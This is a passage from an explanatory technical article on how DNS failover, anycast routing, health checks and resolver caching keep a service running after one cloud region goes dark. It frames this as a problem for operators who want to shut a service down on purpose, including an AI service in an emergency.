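# How DNS failover, anycast and global load balancers reroute traffic away from a dark cloud region, and what must be switched off to stop them

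## How a request finds its way to a cloud region

Large online services run on servers rented from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, which group their data centers into regions. A company that wants its service to survive the loss of a region runs copies of it in several regions and relies on automatic systems to move users from a failed region to a working one, a process called failover.

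Three techniques direct most requests to cloud regions. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, can return the address of a different region if one fails. Anycast routing lets many sites share one address, so packets that can no longer reach one site arrive at another. A global load balancer puts a layer of relay servers between users and regions and picks a region for each connection or request. Engineers built these techniques to keep services running, but the same techniques get in the way when somebody wants a service to stop, because a region that its owner switched off looks the same from the outside as one that burned down.

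### Regions and zones

AWS defines a region as a physical location where it clusters data centers. Each region has at least three availability zones, and each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart. That is far enough that one flood or one failed power supply should not take out two of them, and close enough to keep copies of the same data synchronized. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS had 39 regions in March 2026, three of them in the Middle East.

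Regions are more strictly separated than zones. Each AWS region runs its own full set of storage, database and other services. One goal of this design, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), is that regions can act as standby sites for each other. So the provider has already planned for region B to do the work of region A.

Losing a zone is much less disruptive than losing a region. In October 2026 a power failure took down one zone of Google's London cloud region. Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) reported that services in that zone were unavailable, while some services in the rest of the region had more errors than usual and intermittent network trouble. The region was degraded but still answered requests. Berenberg and Calder (2021), in *Deployment Archetypes for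 Cloud Applications*, a survey by two Google engineers, recommend spreading a service over all three zones of a region, partly because losing one zone then removes a third of the serving capacity rather than half.

A region is dark when it no longer answers requests from outside, whatever the cause. The clearest recent case is AWS's region in Bahrain, where Iranian drone strikes damaged several zones in March 2026. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the region was still effectively offline six months later. In the neighboring United Arab Emirates region, AWS could not recover the data in one of three zones.

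### From a name to an address

A service at the name example.com might run a complete copy of itself in each of three regions, A, B and C. The servers that carry out users' requests in each region are the service's backends. If example.com is a shop, the backends look up the stock and take the payment. To reach them, a user's device starts from an entry point, which is a name, an internet address or a relay server that leads to the backends. The outermost entry point here is the name example.com.

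Suppose a user near region A types that name into a browser. Computers on the internet reach one another by numeric address, such as 192.0.2.44, so the device first needs the address for that name. It sends the name to a resolver, a DNS server that looks up names and stores the answers for a while. The user's internet provider or employer usually runs it. AWS's *How internet traffic is routed to your website or web application* describes what happens if the resolver has no stored answer. The resolver queries a root server at the top of the DNS, then a server responsible for names ending in .com. The .com server returns a list of the authoritative name servers for example.com, which hold the official answer for that name. (A customer of Route 53, AWS's DNS service, has four.) The resolver queries one of these, gets the address and passes it to the browser.

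The address comes with a time to live, or TTL. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines this as how long a resolver may store a record before it should consult the source again. If the operator of example.com sets a TTL of 60 seconds, the resolver may give the same address to everyone who asks during the next minute, and the authoritative name server receives none of those queries. Resolvers also store the list of authoritative name servers, typically for two days according to AWS. The operator can change the official answer at any time, but a user whose resolver holds the old answer will keep using it for a while.

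### From an address to a site

The browser now sends packets to the address. On the way they cross several independently run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A block announced as one unit is called a prefix. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the standard for the protocol, defines a route as a set of destinations paired with the attributes of a path to them. A network announces its prefixes to its neighbors, which pass the announcement on, so distant routers receive routes to places they have no direct link to. The standard supports only forwarding by destination, in which a router looks only at the packet's destination address. A router in the middle of the internet therefore forwards the packet without identifying it as traffic for example.com or for region A.

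A router can also take back a route by sending its neighbor a withdrawal, replacing the route with a new one, or ending the BGP session, which removes every route the two had announced to each other. The last matters most in a power cut, because a router without electricity cannot keep a session up, so its routes are removed even though it sends no withdrawal.

Facebook's services went down in October 2021 after the company stopped making these announcements for the prefixes that contained its authoritative name servers. A faulty configuration change had disrupted its internal network. Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs one of the large public resolvers. Resolvers all over the world could not reach Facebook's name servers and returned errors. Other Facebook addresses still had working routes,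 but they were of little use because nobody could look them up. This is roughly the reverse of a dark region, because losing the entry point was enough to stop the service whatever state the backends were in.

In the simplest arrangement, called unicast, each site has its own address. If the single web server at 192.0.2.44 loses power, packets sent to that address cannot be delivered, even if copies of the service are running elsewhere.

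With anycast, many sites announce the same address and the network delivers each packet to one of them. Several DNS root server operators use it to spread their machines around the world. Abley and Lindqvist (2006) point out in *Operation of Anycast Services* that the routing system chooses the site, based on the layout of the networks and where the request starts. They use "catchment", a term borrowed from geography, for the part of the network whose packets all go to one site. The operator has only limited influence over a catchment's boundaries, and the nearest site in routing terms is not necessarily the fastest to respond.

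### From a site to a backend

The site where the packets arrive may hold no backends, only proxies, which are servers that accept the user's connection and forward the request over a separate one. A global load balancer is a system of such proxies behind one fixed address. Google's has proxies in more than 80 locations, all reachable at a single anycast address, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Load Balancing overview*. Every proxy continuously receives data on which backends are available and how much capacity they have. Google Cloud's *Application capacity optimizations with global load balancing* explains that the proxy normally sends a request to the region closest to the user, or to the next closest if that region is full. So a user's connection can end at a proxy a few kilometers away while a backend on another continent handles the request, and the address doesn't show this. Berenberg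 and Calder name Azure Front Door and AWS Global Accelerator as comparable products from the other two big providers.

DNS, BGP and load balancers each have a data plane, which does the system's daily work, and a control plane, through which people and programs change its settings. The terms come from routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane distributes the rules for moving them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that Route 53's data plane answers queries and runs health checks. Editing the record that leads from example.com to region A is a job for the control plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simple and considers them less likely to fail than control planes, which have many more moving parts. This design helps a provider stay up, but it can make a service harder to stop, because the control plane that takes the order to stop is more likely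 to fail than the data plane that keeps traffic flowing.

### When region A loses power

What happens to example.com when A goes dark depends on how its operator steers traffic.

Suppose an application uses DNS to direct users to three regions, A, B and C, each with its own unicast address. In an example from Berenberg and Calder, half of all DNS answers contain A's address and a quarter each contain B's and C's. A health check, a test request sent repeatedly to decide whether a region may receive traffic, stops getting replies from A. The DNS service then drops A's address and gives B's and C's in half of the answers each, twice as often as before. New lookups lead to a working region, but users whose device or resolver has stored A's address keep trying to reach A until the TTL runs out.

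With anycast, A, B and C all announce the same address. When A's routers lose power, their BGP sessions end, the neighboring networks discard the routes through A, and packets for that address start to arrive at B or C. DNS resolvers don't need a new answer. Users with open connections to A lose them, because B and C have no record of those connections. If A's servers fail but its routers stay up, the routers go on attracting traffic. Abley and Lindqvist describe a way to prevent this, in which the failure of the service triggers the withdrawal of the route.

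With a global load balancer, even less changes for the user. The name and address stay the same, and the proxies, most of which are far from A, send requests to backends in B or C instead of A. If the power cut also takes out a proxy site near A, BGP routes that site's users to the next closest proxy site, which forwards their requests to B or C.

Many services combine these layers. DNS may resolve the service's name to an anycast address with a global load balancer behind it, and the authoritative name servers often have anycast addresses too. If the operator has set up any of this properly, the service should survive the loss of region A. In October 2025 a whole AWS region, us-east-1 in Virginia, failed. Applications confined to that region would have gone down with it, while those built across regions kept running, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators.

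None of these mechanisms takes account of why A went dark. On March 1, 2026, after objects struck an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, the local fire department shut off power to the building and its generators. AWS had to wait for permission to restore it, as 404 Media reported. The fire department's order covered only that site. If a service has healthy copies in other regions, these mechanisms route traffic around an ordered shutdown as they would around any other outage.

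If somebody shuts A down on purpose, nothing in the set-ups described so far stops the service from carrying on in B and C. To stop it, they would have to switch off more than A. How the traffic moves determines what they must switch off, and in what order.

The answer matters for shutting down an AI service in an emergency. Companies that serve AI models to the public rely on the same kind of infrastructure as everyone else. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) notes that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 affected OpenAI along with schools, police departments and governments. An operator or a government might want to stop a model at once because it is causing harm or because an intruder has taken control of it. If the model also runs in regions B and C, cutting the power in region A stops only the machines there, and people who send requests to the model still get answers.

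## How health checks decide that a region is dark

When region A loses power, its BGP sessions end on their own, but DNS services and load balancers have to detect the loss through health checks. A health check repeatedly sends a request to an address, tests each reply, and marks the address healthy or unhealthy based on a run of passes or failures. An unhealthy address normally gets no new traffic.

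The check tests one address, which AWS calls the endpoint, and the operator of example.com uses the result to judge the whole region behind it. The accuracy of that judgment depends on how much of the region the request tests.

### What a check can test

The simplest check only opens a connection. Most web traffic runs over TCP, a protocol in which two machines exchange a few packets to set up a connection before they send data. The check passes if A completes that exchange. This shows that some machine in A has power, a network link and a program that accepts connections, but little else.

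An HTTP check also requests a page and reads the reply's status code, a three-digit number such as 200 for success or 503 for an unavailable service. Route 53 counts any code in the 200s or 300s as a pass, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*. Google Cloud's checks accept only 200, as Google Cloud's *Health checks overview* explains. Codes in the 300s are mostly redirects, so if a fault made A's servers redirect every visitor to an error page, Route 53 would still treat A as healthy, but Google Cloud would not.

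In a string check, Route 53 also searches the first 5,120 bytes of the reply body for a phrase the operator chooses. To bring the check much closer to what a customer does, the operator of example.com could choose "stock lookup ok" and write a page that prints it only after a successful query to the stock database.

Route 53 can also determine a status without contacting the region. A calculated check monitors up to 255 other checks and passes if the number of healthy ones meets a minimum set by the operator. An alarm check uses CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, to track a metric such as the rate of failed payments.

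Alarm checks depend on metrics, which a dark region may stop sending. The operator chooses in advance whether missing data sets the check to healthy, sets it to unhealthy or leaves it at its last known status. With the last option, a region that was healthy until the power went out could stay "healthy" while it is dark. AWS's *Values that you specify when you create or update health checks* advises against using the last known status for metrics that go missing often or for more than a few hours.

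### Who does the checking

Route 53's health checkers sit in locations around the world and test A from outside. If A loses its links to the rest of the internet, the checks fail even if every server in A is working. That is the right result for a DNS service, because users couldn't reach A either.

A global load balancer instead checks whether its proxies can use A's backends. Google Cloud therefore sends the checks for its load balancers over its own internal network, usually from 5 to 10 machines at once. The operator has to allow traffic from these machines through the firewall, or the load balancer will treat working backends as unhealthy.

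A proxy can also detect failing servers from the real requests that pass through it. This is called passive health checking. *Outlier detection* describes how Envoy, an open-source proxy, does this. Envoy counts the errors from each server, including timeouts, broken connections and replies with a code in the 500s. After a set number of errors in a row, it stops sending requests to that server for a while, and the pause gets longer each time the server fails again.

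Passive checking tests exactly what users do, but some users' requests have to fail first. It also can't show when a server has recovered, because the server no longer gets any requests. Envoy tries the server again when the pause is over. Operators usually run active checks as well, but by default a successful active check can end the pause early. A server with a working health page and a broken shop may then go straight back into use. Envoy has a setting to prevent this.

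### How Route 53 reaches a verdict

By default, 16 checkers in eight AWS regions test each endpoint, according to AWS's *Creating Disaster Recovery Mechanisms Using Amazon Route 53*. The checkers don't coordinate, and each sends a request every 30 seconds, or every 10 seconds for an extra charge. In an HTTP check, the endpoint has four seconds to accept the connection and another two to return a status code. A string check allows two more seconds for the text, and a check that only opens a TCP connection allows ten seconds in total.

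The failure threshold is the number of checks in a row that an endpoint must fail before its status changes. The default is 3, and operators have been able to choose any value from 1 to 10 since AWS (2014) made it adjustable. If the endpoint replies before the count reaches the threshold, the count goes back to zero (AWS, *How Amazon Route 53 checks the health of your resources*). The threshold also applies to recovery, so by default an unhealthy region must pass three checks in a row before it is considered healthy again.

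Route 53 then combines the checkers' results and treats A as healthy if more than 18% of them report it healthy. Three of the 16 checkers (18.75%) are enough to keep A in service, so Route 53 treats A as unhealthy only when at least 14 checkers report it unhealthy.

The threshold is this low because a checker in Tokyo that gets no reply can't distinguish a failure of A from a failure on the path between Tokyo and A. AWS set the figure so that an endpoint doesn't become unhealthy only because network trouble has isolated it from some of the checkers. Removing a working region would turn away users who could still reach it and push their load onto B and C. The threshold is still high enough to require healthy reports from more than one location. If AWS spreads the sixteen checkers evenly across eight regions, each region has two, which is one short of the three reports needed to keep A in service.

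Cloudflare's *Server and pool health* describes a majority rule. Three data centers in each selected region test the endpoint. A region counts as healthy if most of its data centers get a good reply, and the endpoint counts as healthy if most regions are healthy. With all 13 regions selected, failures at 14 of the 39 data centers (36%) can be enough to take an endpoint out of service, if two occur in each of seven regions. The equivalent figure for Route 53 is 88%.

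Google Cloud's load balancers use an even stricter rule, under which a single checking machine can mark a backend as unhealthy. The checks stay inside Google's network, so trouble on the public internet is much less likely to cause a false alarm.

### How long detection takes

Suppose A falls silent just after it has answered a checker. This is the worst moment, because the checker won't notice anything until its next request, one full interval later. With a threshold of 3, the third unanswered request leaves after three intervals, and the checker then waits until the timeout before it records the failure. If the checker sends its requests at a fixed rhythm:

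worst-case detection time = threshold × interval + timeout

A region without power never accepts the connection, so an HTTP check fails at its four-second connection timeout. Detection therefore takes 3 × 10 + 4 = 34 seconds with the fast interval and 3 × 30 + 4 = 94 seconds with the standard one.

If the failure comes just before a request, detection takes one interval less: 24 seconds with the fast interval or 64 with the standard one. Route 53 will usually take closer to the maximum time, because 14 checkers have to record a third failure. If the 16 checkers' requests fall at random points in the interval, the fourteenth checker records its third failure after about 32 seconds on average with the fast interval and 89 with the standard one. The low threshold for counting A as healthy, which protects it from false alarms, therefore also delays the response to a real failure, though only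 by a few seconds.

Detection could be slower than the formula's result for two reasons. AWS defines the interval as the time from one reply to the next request. If a checker also waits a full interval after each timeout, every failed check takes the interval plus the timeout, and the worst cases become 42 and 102 seconds. The formula also omits the time the results take to travel from the checkers to Route 53's DNS servers.

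The operator's settings matter much more. Detection takes 14 seconds with a threshold of 1 and the fast interval, and just over five minutes with a threshold of 10 and the standard interval.

Azure Traffic Manager, Microsoft's DNS-based equivalent, is slower by default. It checks each endpoint every 30 seconds, with a 10-second timeout, and tolerates three failures before marking the endpoint unhealthy on the fourth.

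| Service, with default settings | Interval | Timeout | Failures needed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 53 (HTTP check) | 30 s | 4 s | 3 | 94 s |
| Azure Traffic Manager | 30 s | 10 s | 4 | 130 s |
| Google Cloud load balancer | 5 s | 5 s | 2 | 15 s |

For the two DNS services, users with a stored answer wait longer, because the TTL comes on top.

Operators can speed up Azure's failover by setting a 10-second interval between checks, a 5-second timeout and no tolerated failures. Microsoft says failover can take less than 10 seconds with settings like these and no DNS caching. The formula gives a worst case of 15 seconds, so failover takes less than 10 only if the region fails within about five seconds of the next check. Microsoft also warns that with no tolerated failures, a brief fault can take a working endpoint out of service.

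### Regions that are slow or half broken

Health checks easily detect a silent region, but a slow one may pass or fail depending on which page the check requests. If region A's health page takes three seconds to return a status code after the connection opens, Route 53 counts a failure. But health pages tend to be small and simple, so A might return one in a few milliseconds while customers wait half a minute for the checkout.

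Engineers call it a gray failure when some parts of a system detect a fault and others don't. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on failures in data center networks, describes a server with a faulty processor core or a degraded link between its GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The application becomes extremely slow, but the server still answers every check and returns code 200 from its health page, so the infrastructure treats it as healthy.

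Alarm checks can miss gray failures too, because averages hide them. In an example from AWS's *Gray failures*, three applications use the same system, and an alarm goes off when the system's average delay exceeds 60 milliseconds. One application's delay rises from 50 to 70 milliseconds, a 40% increase that may be enough to break it. The other two are unaffected, so the average comes to just under 60 and the alarm does not go off.

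A region can also pass every health check after it has lost its database. In an AWS demonstration, the operator points a small recommendation service at a database table that doesn't exist. Users' requests fail, but all the servers still report as healthy because their health page always returns success. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* calls checks of the server alone "shallow" and checks that include its dependencies "deep".

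A deep check would have caught the missing table. But if regions A, B and C all depend on the same database, a single database fault makes all three unhealthy at once and leaves no healthy region to take the traffic.

Built-in checks may test less than an operator expects. API Gateway is an AWS service that receives requests on behalf of an application. Route 53 has an option to evaluate its health, but AWS warns that this option marks a region as failed only when API Gateway itself is unavailable there, so the application behind it can be down for a long time while the region still counts as healthy.

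Health checks can also miss an expired certificate. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real example.com, and warn users away if one has expired. The HTTPS checks of Route 53, Azure and Google Cloud all ignore expiry dates, so A could pass every check while most customers get a security warning instead of the shop.

### Checkers that disagree and checks that flap

Sometimes the checkers return conflicting results because the internet has split. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* gives the example of a partition that cuts South America off from other continents. Suppose region A is in São Paulo. Route 53's DNS servers in São Paulo mostly receive results from nearby checkers, which can still reach A, so they keep returning A's address. The DNS servers in Ohio have poor access to the checkers in São Paulo, so they may treat A as unhealthy and return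 B's or C's address instead.

Both answers are useful to the people who get them, since users in Brazil can reach A and users in Ohio can't. But an operator in Ohio who is trying to stop the service can't take an unhealthy status as proof that A has stopped serving users.

A region can also flap, or switch back and forth between passing and failing. With a threshold of 3, region A could fail two of every three checks indefinitely and still be marked healthy, because each good reply resets the count. Most users' requests might be failing the whole time. AWS confirms that a flapping endpoint doesn't fail a Route 53 health check, and notes that an operator who relies on automatic checks can't force a failover during intermittent trouble.

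A lower threshold would catch this, but a region might drop out and return every minute or so, as some of AWS's load balancers did in the October 2025 outage. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* lists overly sensitive detection and the lack of a waiting period before traffic returns as common mistakes. For one design with a database copied between two regions, AWS recommends against automatic failover and leaves the decision to a person.

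### A shutdown on purpose looks like an accident

A checker records only whether a good reply arrived in time. Route 53 therefore responds to an ordered shutdown of region A as it does to any other failure, and starts directing new lookups to B and C within 34 or 94 seconds.

If an owner stops a web application, Azure Traffic Manager may show its status as "Stopped" instead of "Degraded", the label for failed checks. In both cases, Traffic Manager sends new users to another endpoint if a healthy one exists.

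Traffic can also return without anyone deciding to send it back. AWS's *How do I prevent the automatic failback in active-passive failover configurations* explains that Route 53 returns to the primary region as soon as that region's health check passes, unless the operator has prevented this. A technician who restarts A's servers to inspect them after an ordered shutdown could accidentally put the service back online.

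The operator can override the check and mark A as withdrawn. On Azure, the operator does this by disabling A's endpoint. Traffic Manager then stops checking A and leaves it out of its DNS answers, whether or not A's servers are running.

Disabling a health check has nearly the opposite effect in Route 53, which always counts a disabled check as healthy and so keeps sending users to A. AWS tells operators who want to stop the traffic to invert the check, which swaps its healthy and unhealthy results (AWS, *Inverting health checks*). This works as long as A is running. Once A loses power, the health check's requests fail, the inverted check becomes healthy, and Route 53 sends users to a dark region. Disabling the check as well as inverting it avoids this problem, because its status then stays unhealthy whatever happens in A.

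AWS also offers an on/off switch, described in *About routing control*. When an operator sets the switch for A to "Off", the linked Route 53 health check takes A out of service without testing anything in A.

A cheaper method uses an inverted health check that requests a particular file from region B's storage. While the file is missing, the request fails, so the inverted check passes and region A keeps its traffic. When the operator creates the file, the request succeeds and A is marked unhealthy. The inversion prevents an accidental failover if B's storage goes down, because the request then fails just as it does when the file is missing.

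With any of these methods, stopping example.com means withdrawing A, B and C together, and some of the tools make that difficult. AWS advertises safety rules for its switches that block dangerous actions, such as turning off all endpoints. If all three regions merely fail their checks, Route 53 treats them all as healthy again. Azure operators can stop everything more directly by disabling the whole profile, which is the set of endpoints behind one name. Traffic Manager then answers every lookup with a message that the name does not exist.

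## DNS failover and the caches that delay it

Once health checks mark region A as unhealthy, the authoritative name servers for example.com have to stop giving out A's address. They can do this quickly because the operator entered the addresses of all three regions in advance, so the servers only have to skip one. Traffic takes longer to move because resolvers, browsers and other programs keep using the answers they stored before A failed.

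### How the name servers change their answer

In Route 53, the operator creates a record for each region under the same name and chooses a routing policy to select among them. According to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 chooses records when health checking is configured*, when a query arrives, Route 53 picks a record by that policy and looks at its latest health check result, without testing the region at that moment. If the record is healthy, Route 53 returns its address. Otherwise it picks again by the same policy until it finds a healthy one.

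The simplest policy uses a pair of failover records, a primary (A) and a secondary (B). Route 53 gives every user A's address while A is healthy and B's address when only B is healthy. If both are unhealthy, it returns A's address again. The health check on the secondary is optional, but a record without one always counts as healthy, so if the operator leaves it out, Route 53 will send users to B even when both regions are dark.

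Weighted records can produce the earlier split, with half of all answers for A and a quarter each for B and C, using weights of 2, 1 and 1. When A fails, Route 53 rejects every pick of A and draws again. Route 53 ignores a record with a weight of 0 until every record with a higher weight has failed. A region with a weight of 0 therefore gets no users in normal times, and anyone using current traffic to decide what to shut down would miss it.

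With latency records, Route 53 returns the address of the region with the lowest measured delay for the user. If that is A and A is dark, the user gets the next fastest healthy region. The name server normally sees only the resolver's address, so it may choose a region that suits the resolver better than the user. Some resolvers pass on part of the user's address to fix this, but *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) points out that no standard requires them to. With multivalue records, Route 53 puts up to eight healthy addresses into one answer, and the user's device can try them in turn.

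Operators can also build trees of records. An alias record points to another record or to an AWS resource, such as a load balancer, instead of an address. If the operator turns on Evaluate Target Health, Route 53 treats the alias as healthy only if its target is healthy. Suppose the primary record for example.com is an alias for a weighted group of A and B, and the secondary record holds C's address. The group counts as healthy as long as one member is, so when A goes dark, B gets all the users and C gets none. Route 53 returns C's address only if B fails too. Without Evaluate Target Health, the primary always counts as healthy, so Route 53 keeps returning an address from the group even after both A and B fail.

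Other providers offer much the same rules, although *Expressive Boundedness of Authoritative DNS Response Selection* (2026) notes that they differ in structure and terminology. Azure Traffic Manager's "priority" method works like failover records but takes a ranked list, so B can take over from A, and C from B. Its "weighted", "performance" and "multivalue" methods correspond to Route 53's weighted, latency and multivalue records. Traffic Manager doesn't accept a weight of zero, so an operator keeps a region out of the answers by disabling its endpoint. The operator sets one TTL for the whole profile, and it can be as low as 0 seconds.

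### How long the switch takes

For a user whose resolver has stored A's address, the wait has three parts: the time to detect the failure, the time the new status takes to reach all the name servers, and whatever remains of the TTL. Using the worst-case detection times worked out earlier, and leaving out the middle part for now, the last resolver that respects the TTL drops A's address after:

| Health checks | Detection | Total with a 60 s TTL | Total with a 300 s TTL |
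|---|---|---|---|
| Route 53, 10 s interval | 34 s | 94 s | 334 s |
| Route 53, 30 s interval | 94 s | 154 s | 394 s |
| Azure Traffic Manager, default checks | 130 s | 190 s | 430 s |

The middle part is harder to estimate. *Measuring Update Performance and Consistency*, a study of eight managed DNS providers, measured how long an edited record takes to reach all of a provider's name servers. Updates took around 30 seconds on average on Route 53 and Google Cloud DNS, and occasionally more than a minute. Health results don't travel the same way as edits and may well arrive faster, so 30 seconds is a cautious allowance. Adding it would bring the 154 seconds in the table to about three minutes.

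Most users wait less than the total. A busy resolver looks up example.com again as soon as its stored answer expires, so at the moment of the switch that answer is equally likely to have any age between zero and the full TTL. With a TTL of 60 seconds, a resolver whose answer is 45 seconds old will drop it 15 seconds later. After those 15 seconds, every resolver whose answer was more than 45 seconds old has dropped it, which is a quarter of them. In general, with a TTL of T seconds, the share of resolvers that still hold the old answer t seconds after the switch is:

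share = 1 − t/T

This is a straight line that starts at 100% and reaches zero after exactly one TTL.

With the weights above, half of the stored answers contain A's address. If A fails and Route 53 takes 94 seconds to detect it, half of the resolvers are still directing users to A at that point. With a 60-second TTL, that share falls to a quarter 30 seconds after detection and reaches zero 154 seconds after the failure. With a 300-second TTL, falling to a quarter takes 150 seconds after detection.

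Resolvers that receive few queries for a name are less likely to return the old address after a failover. If a resolver gets one query a minute for example.com on average and the TTL is 60 seconds, it has a cached answer only about half of the time. Otherwise, it sends the next query to the name servers and gets the new address.

Both TTLs in the table are realistic. Engelbart, Kosek and colleagues (2025), in *From req/res to pub/sub*, looked up the 10,000 most popular domains in June 2025 and found that the TTLs of address records cluster at 20, 60, 300, 600, 1,200 and 3,600 seconds. The lowest values are common among content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve copies of other companies' websites from many places and use DNS to steer users between them. *The Internet Runs on Names* gives an example of a steering record with an 8-second TTL. But Zhu, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in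 *The Best of Both Worlds*, put the median TTL for popular domains at around ten minutes. With that TTL, failover using Route 53's standard checks could take eleven and a half minutes even if no resolver kept the record past its TTL.

An answer often passes through several caches on its way to the user, such as those in a resolver, a home router and the device itself. A correct resolver passes on only the time remaining, so an answer with 20 seconds left in the resolver has 20 seconds left in the router, and all the copies expire after one TTL. Engelbart and colleagues give the worst case as the TTL multiplied by the number of caches, which holds only if each cache restarts the TTL.

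### Resolvers that keep answers too long

Some resolvers do not respect the TTL. RIPE Labs tested this with small measurement devices that volunteers host on their networks. Each device looked up its own unique name, so no resolver could already have the answer cached, and every record had a TTL of 333 seconds. Of 6,587 resolvers, 4.17% returned a higher TTL and 1.97% a clearly lower one. Raising the TTL keeps users on an old address for longer, while lowering it only causes extra lookups.

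Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues ran a larger test in *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild* (2023), using a commercial service that relays web requests through people's home devices. They set up their own name server and web server and had a home device fetch a page under a previously unused name. The name server gave each resolver a different address, so the researchers could tell which resolver had supplied the address the device contacted. After the TTL expired, they changed the record to a new address and had the same device fetch the page again. If it still went to the old address, something between the device and the name server had kept the answer past its TTL.

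A device can also cache an answer itself. To separate the two causes, Bhowmick and colleagues counted only resolvers that they could observe through at least five devices. With a TTL of one minute, 745 of 8,524 resolvers (8.74%) consistently extended it. The share fell as the TTL rose, to 6.53% at five minutes, 2.87% at fifteen, 2.53% at thirty and 0.31% at an hour. Every resolver that extended a longer TTL also extended the shorter ones. This pattern fits resolvers that enforce a minimum storage time, which common resolver software lets operators set. If a resolver's minimum is ten minutes, cutting the TTL of example.com from five minutes to one does not make the resolver refresh its answer any sooner.

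The share of tested devices that got expired answers varied widely by country, with 86% in Togo, 62% in China and 15% in Russia. Resolvers run by internet providers seemed more likely to extend TTLs than public ones. Consistent with this, *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025) tested public resolvers and found inflated TTLs only in rare cases. So the 8.74% can't be read as a share of users. If most of example.com's customers live in a country where a large provider enforces a minimum TTL, its failover will be much slower than one would expect from the worldwide figure.

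### Devices that keep answers too long

The earliest well-known study, by Pang, Akella and colleagues (2004), examined the whole path from name server to user, using access records from several busy websites and a large CDN. It found that about 47% of clients and their resolvers used expired answers, mostly more than two hours after they expired, and concluded that DNS is "at best a coarse-grained mechanism" for controlling traffic. A network operator objected in *DNS TTL adherence*, a message to an operators' mailing list, that the results were greatly at odds with experience. The operator had often traced apparent violations to authoritative servers that had not updated when their owners thought they had.

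Later studies avoided that problem by monitoring lookups and connections together. Callahan, Allman and Rabinovich (2013), in *On Modern DNS Behavior and Properties*, monitored about 90 homes near Case Western Reserve University in Ohio for 14 months. They recorded each DNS answer with its TTL, then checked when a device in the same home connected to the address in that answer. They found that 13.7% of TCP connections used an expired answer, at a median of 168 seconds after expiry. The monitor sat between the homes and the resolvers, and the two main resolvers had passed a test of their TTL handling, so devices and home routers were probably reusing the expired answers.

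In *Putting DNS in Context*, Allman (2020) studied the same neighborhood again, using a week of data from February 2019. Of the 4.8 million connections that reused an answer already stored in the home, 22.2% used an expired one. These made up just under a tenth of all connections in the data. The median one came 890 seconds after the answer expired, and one in ten came more than five hours after. Zhu and colleagues cite the 890-second median as evidence that a low TTL can't guarantee a fast failover.

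The newest home measurements show the same pattern with shorter delays. Yu, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of DNS in Residential Internet Use*, recorded traffic from 530 Columbia University apartments for four separate hours a day over a month. They found that 13% of flows (roughly, connections) started after the DNS record had expired, half of them more than 56 seconds late. They searched for a matching lookup only up to five hours before each recording, so they would have missed some of the very late connections that Allman counted. All three home studies cover a few hundred households at most, in two American university neighborhoods, and they provide little evidence about phones on mobile networks or servers that call other servers.

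Flavel, Mani and Maltz (2014), in *Re-evaluating the responsiveness of DNS-based network control*, came closer to measuring a switch directly. With a TTL of 20 seconds, 90% of user requests had moved to a new answer within 60 seconds, but 2% of users were still on the old one after 15 minutes. For example.com, this suggests that most customers would move quickly, but a few would still see an error page 15 minutes later.

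This happens partly because programs often don't receive the TTL. The standard function for looking up a name, getaddrinfo, returns addresses without it, so a program that stores the result has to set its own expiry time. By default, Java programs keep a successful answer for 30 seconds whatever the TTL. In older set-ups with Java's security manager switched on, they kept it until the program restarted.

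Browsers also have a security reason to keep using an old address. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious website first gives its real address, then changes its DNS record to point to a machine inside the visitor's home network so that a script on the page can reach that machine. A browser can block this by continuing to use the first address it received, which is called pinning. Callahan and colleagues suspected that pinning caused most of the late connections they saw.

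### Connections that outlive the answer

A device looks up a name only when it opens a new connection. If a customer's app opened a connection to A an hour ago and keeps it open, changing the DNS record does not affect that connection.

Clients send a lot of traffic to addresses whose DNS records have expired. *PAINTER* (Koch, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 80% of the traffic from the Columbia apartments to one of the three largest clouds went out at least five minutes after the record expired. The abstract of a talk on the same research at DNS-OARC (2023), an organization for DNS operators and researchers, identifies that cloud as Microsoft's. For the other two clouds, 20% of the traffic went out at least a minute after expiry. Connections opened before the record expired carried about twice as much of the late traffic as new connections to old addresses.

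When A loses power, DNS failover works better than these numbers suggest, because open connections to A break and devices have to open new ones, and may look up the name again. Devices can be slow to notice the break, though. With default settings, Linux keeps resending unanswered data for about 15 minutes before it gives up on a connection, although many applications set shorter limits. The 80% figure fully applies when A is still running and the operator only wants to move users away from it, because existing connections stay on A until something closes them.

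### Devices that try the next address

A device that has several addresses for example.com can get around a dark region without waiting for a new DNS answer. The IETF recommends that a program try the addresses one after another, starting the next attempt if the previous one has had no reply after about a quarter of a second. If the stored answer lists A, B and C, and A is in the dark region, a device that tries A first loses about a quarter of a second and then connects to B. Even an old answer is enough if one of its addresses still works.

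Few services were set up this way in the homes that Callahan and colleagues monitored. For 79% of names, answers contained one address on average. When an answer contained several, they were less than ten miles apart on average in over 93% of cases. A second address that close helps if one server fails, but it is probably in the same region and would go dark when the region does.

Listing all three regions also gives the operator less control over where customers connect. Resolvers rotate the order of the addresses, and about 60% or more of connections went to the first one on the list, so a customer near region A might be sent to region C on another continent. Some programs never try the second address, because common programming languages include a convenience function that returns only the first.

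The retries also work against a deliberate shutdown of A, because devices that hold all three addresses move to B within a second, before any health check has failed.

### Short or long TTLs

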